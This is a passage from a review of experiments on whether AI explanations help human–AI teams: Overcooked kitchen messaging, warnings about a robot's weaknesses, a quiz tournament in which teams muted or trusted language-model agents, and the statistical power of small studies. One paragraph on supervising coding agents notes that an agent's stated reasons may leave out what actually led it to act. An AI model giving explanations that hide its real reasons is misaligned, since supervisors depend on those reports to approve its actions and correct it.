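- the person was in the agent's way
- the agent chose a subtask essential to the recipe
- the agent had travelled a set distance since the last message
- the manager switched to a new subtask

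At least six seconds had to pass between messages.

The 38 participants each played four 80-second rounds. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 saw each one as text for four seconds, and 10 heard the same words from a synthetic voice. The researchers expected speech to interfere less with a task that keeps the eyes busy.

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved scores. Participants without explanations averaged 125 points, and those with them averaged 114 (p = 0.14). The text and audio groups scored about the same, and neither workload nor teamwork ratings differed significantly.

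Scores rose by an average of 11.2 points per round with audio explanations, 8.0 with text and 5.4 with none. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations might help people adapt faster even if they don't raise the best score a person reaches. The differences in improvement were not significant either (p = 0.24), and a group that starts with lower scores has more room to improve.

The participants' comments suggest two problems with timing. Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until later rounds, so they effectively played the earlier rounds without explanations. The manager also sometimes changed subtask after a message had gone out, so the person was told that the agent was going to the pot and then saw it turn away. A message can become wrong within seconds, and a partner who acts on it may do worse than one who only watches the agent.

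*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares how different types of explanation affect performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference in a changing spaceflight simulation. Measuring workload and awareness in the same experiment makes it easier to weigh one against the other. The two Minecraft experiments used separate groups of people, so they cannot show whether the builders who understood the robot best were the ones who slowed down.

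### Explaining weaknesses

An explanation can also tell people where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose the robot that brings boxes to the van often misjudges the weight of wet ones. Of 1,000 boxes, 100 are wet, and the robot misjudges 40 of those and 10 of the other 900. If the loader reads one sentence about this weakness before work starts, she can catch 40 of the 50 errors by checking only the 100 wet boxes.

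*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports that explaining an AI's weaknesses helped people who used its decision support to manage a constantly changing process. The finding shows that an explanation can help even when the process doesn't pause while the person reads.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites this work to argue that guidance should help most when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases. If the loader were as bad as the robot at judging wet boxes, the warning would not help her. Someone also has to find the robot's weakness first, and it must be simple enough to remember.

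Difficult cases may also justify more detail. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* studied people who diagnosed spacecraft faults with advice from an AI agent. They performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the more advanced explanations helped particularly in those cases. Because this was an advice task, the result may not apply to people who must act at the same time as the agent. Still, it suggests that a system could give brief explanations in routine cases and more detailed ones when its confidence is low.

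### Quiz teams and the supervision of language-model agents

People who work with language-model agents have to decide whether to let an agent act without checking it first, and whether to accept what it proposes. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied both decisions in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players, 16 AI agents and 24 games. Each team had up to three people and two agents. Teams chose their agents from a pool without any information about how the agents worked.

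In the first type of question, anyone on the team, including the agents, could interrupt with an answer. A wrong answer could lose points for the team and shut all of its members out of the question. Teams could prevent this by muting an agent for the rest of the game. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. Eight of the nine teams earned more points on average by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than was ideal, when the agent might already have lost points for the team.

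For the second type of question, the people first agreed on an answer by themselves. They then saw each agent's answer, confidence and explanation, and chose a final answer together.

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| People before seeing the agents' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent on each question, chosen with perfect foresight | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

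The teams did better than they would have by picking the better agent every time, which is strong evidence of synergy. The choice of questions made this result more likely, because their writers aimed to make them hard for both people and AI while letting each make up for the other's weaknesses.

The explanations seem to have had little influence on teams' decisions. An observer with quiz experience watched the recordings and noted what teams relied on when they revised their answers. They relied on agreement between the agents in 54.8% of these decisions, the people's own knowledge in 35.0%, explanations in 4.4% and confidence scores in 2.2%. The figure for explanations may be too low, since the observer could note only what teams mentioned aloud, and a player might read an explanation without discussing it.

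When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, people abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. But people also tended to favour explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Coherent reasoning and evidence that the agent had understood the question were better signs of a correct answer.

Teams also learned which agents to believe. When the two agents disagreed, how often teams picked the right answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Teams regularly saw results, which may have taught them more than the explanations did.

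Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so their study can't show what would have happened without them. An agent that cites clues well may also answer better, or may cite them well mainly on easier questions. The agents were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are old by 2026 standards.

Someone supervising an agent that writes software or operates a computer makes decisions similar to those in the quiz. Approving a plan resembles accepting an answer, and letting the agent run unattended resembles leaving it unmuted. But a quiz player soon learns whether an answer was right, while a supervisor may approve a reasonable plan that fails 30 steps later. The agent's stated reasons may also leave out what led it to act. A supervisor therefore has less to learn from than the quiz teams did, and depends more on reasons she can check herself, such as "the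 login test fails at line 40".

Reading explanations also takes time from a supervisor's other work. If an agent takes 40 steps and each reason takes 15 seconds to read, a supervisor who reads them all spends ten minutes. If she reads the plan for one minute and then checks only three steps that would be hard to undo, she spends less than two. Like Fernandes and Sardinha's selective messages, this risks leaving out a moment that mattered. The quiz results do not show how well either approach would work for a supervisor, since each question required only one short answer.

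### Which null results are too small

Several of these experiments found no significant benefit from explanations, but small experiments often miss real effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% threshold, an experiment needs roughly

people per group = 16 / d²

Detecting a medium-sized effect of 0.5 requires 64 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 400. Detecting an effect of 0.09, Haag's average for adding explanations to advice, would require almost 2,000 per group. None of the experiments on teamwork had groups close to these sizes.

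| Comparison | People | Effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Visible or hidden tree in Overcooked | 10 and 10 | 1.3 |
| Explanations or none during Overcooked | 24 and 14 | 1.0 |
| Text or audio during Overcooked | 14 and 10 | 1.2 |

The comparison of visible and hidden trees is therefore far too small to show that reading a partner's policy is useless. The lack of a significant difference between an editable tree and an opaque network in one kitchen also does not show that the two are equally good. The Minecraft test compared each novice with himself or herself, which makes it more sensitive, but 13 people are still too few to rule out a useful benefit from the trees.

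Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that their experiment was too small to reliably detect effects of the size they observed. Based on the published averages and test result, the 95% interval for the effect of explanations runs from about 25 points lower to 4 points higher, compared with an average of 125 without them. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for people like the participants, who rated their familiarity with games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, but a small benefit or considerable harm is still possible. The experiment included too few inexperienced players to show whether novices would gain from short messages, as novices did in Minecraft.

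Small samples make positive results less reliable too. With ten people per group, a difference has to be about 0.9 standard deviations to reach significance, so significant differences tend to be overestimates. Editing a partner's tree probably does help in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, but a larger experiment would likely show a smaller benefit.
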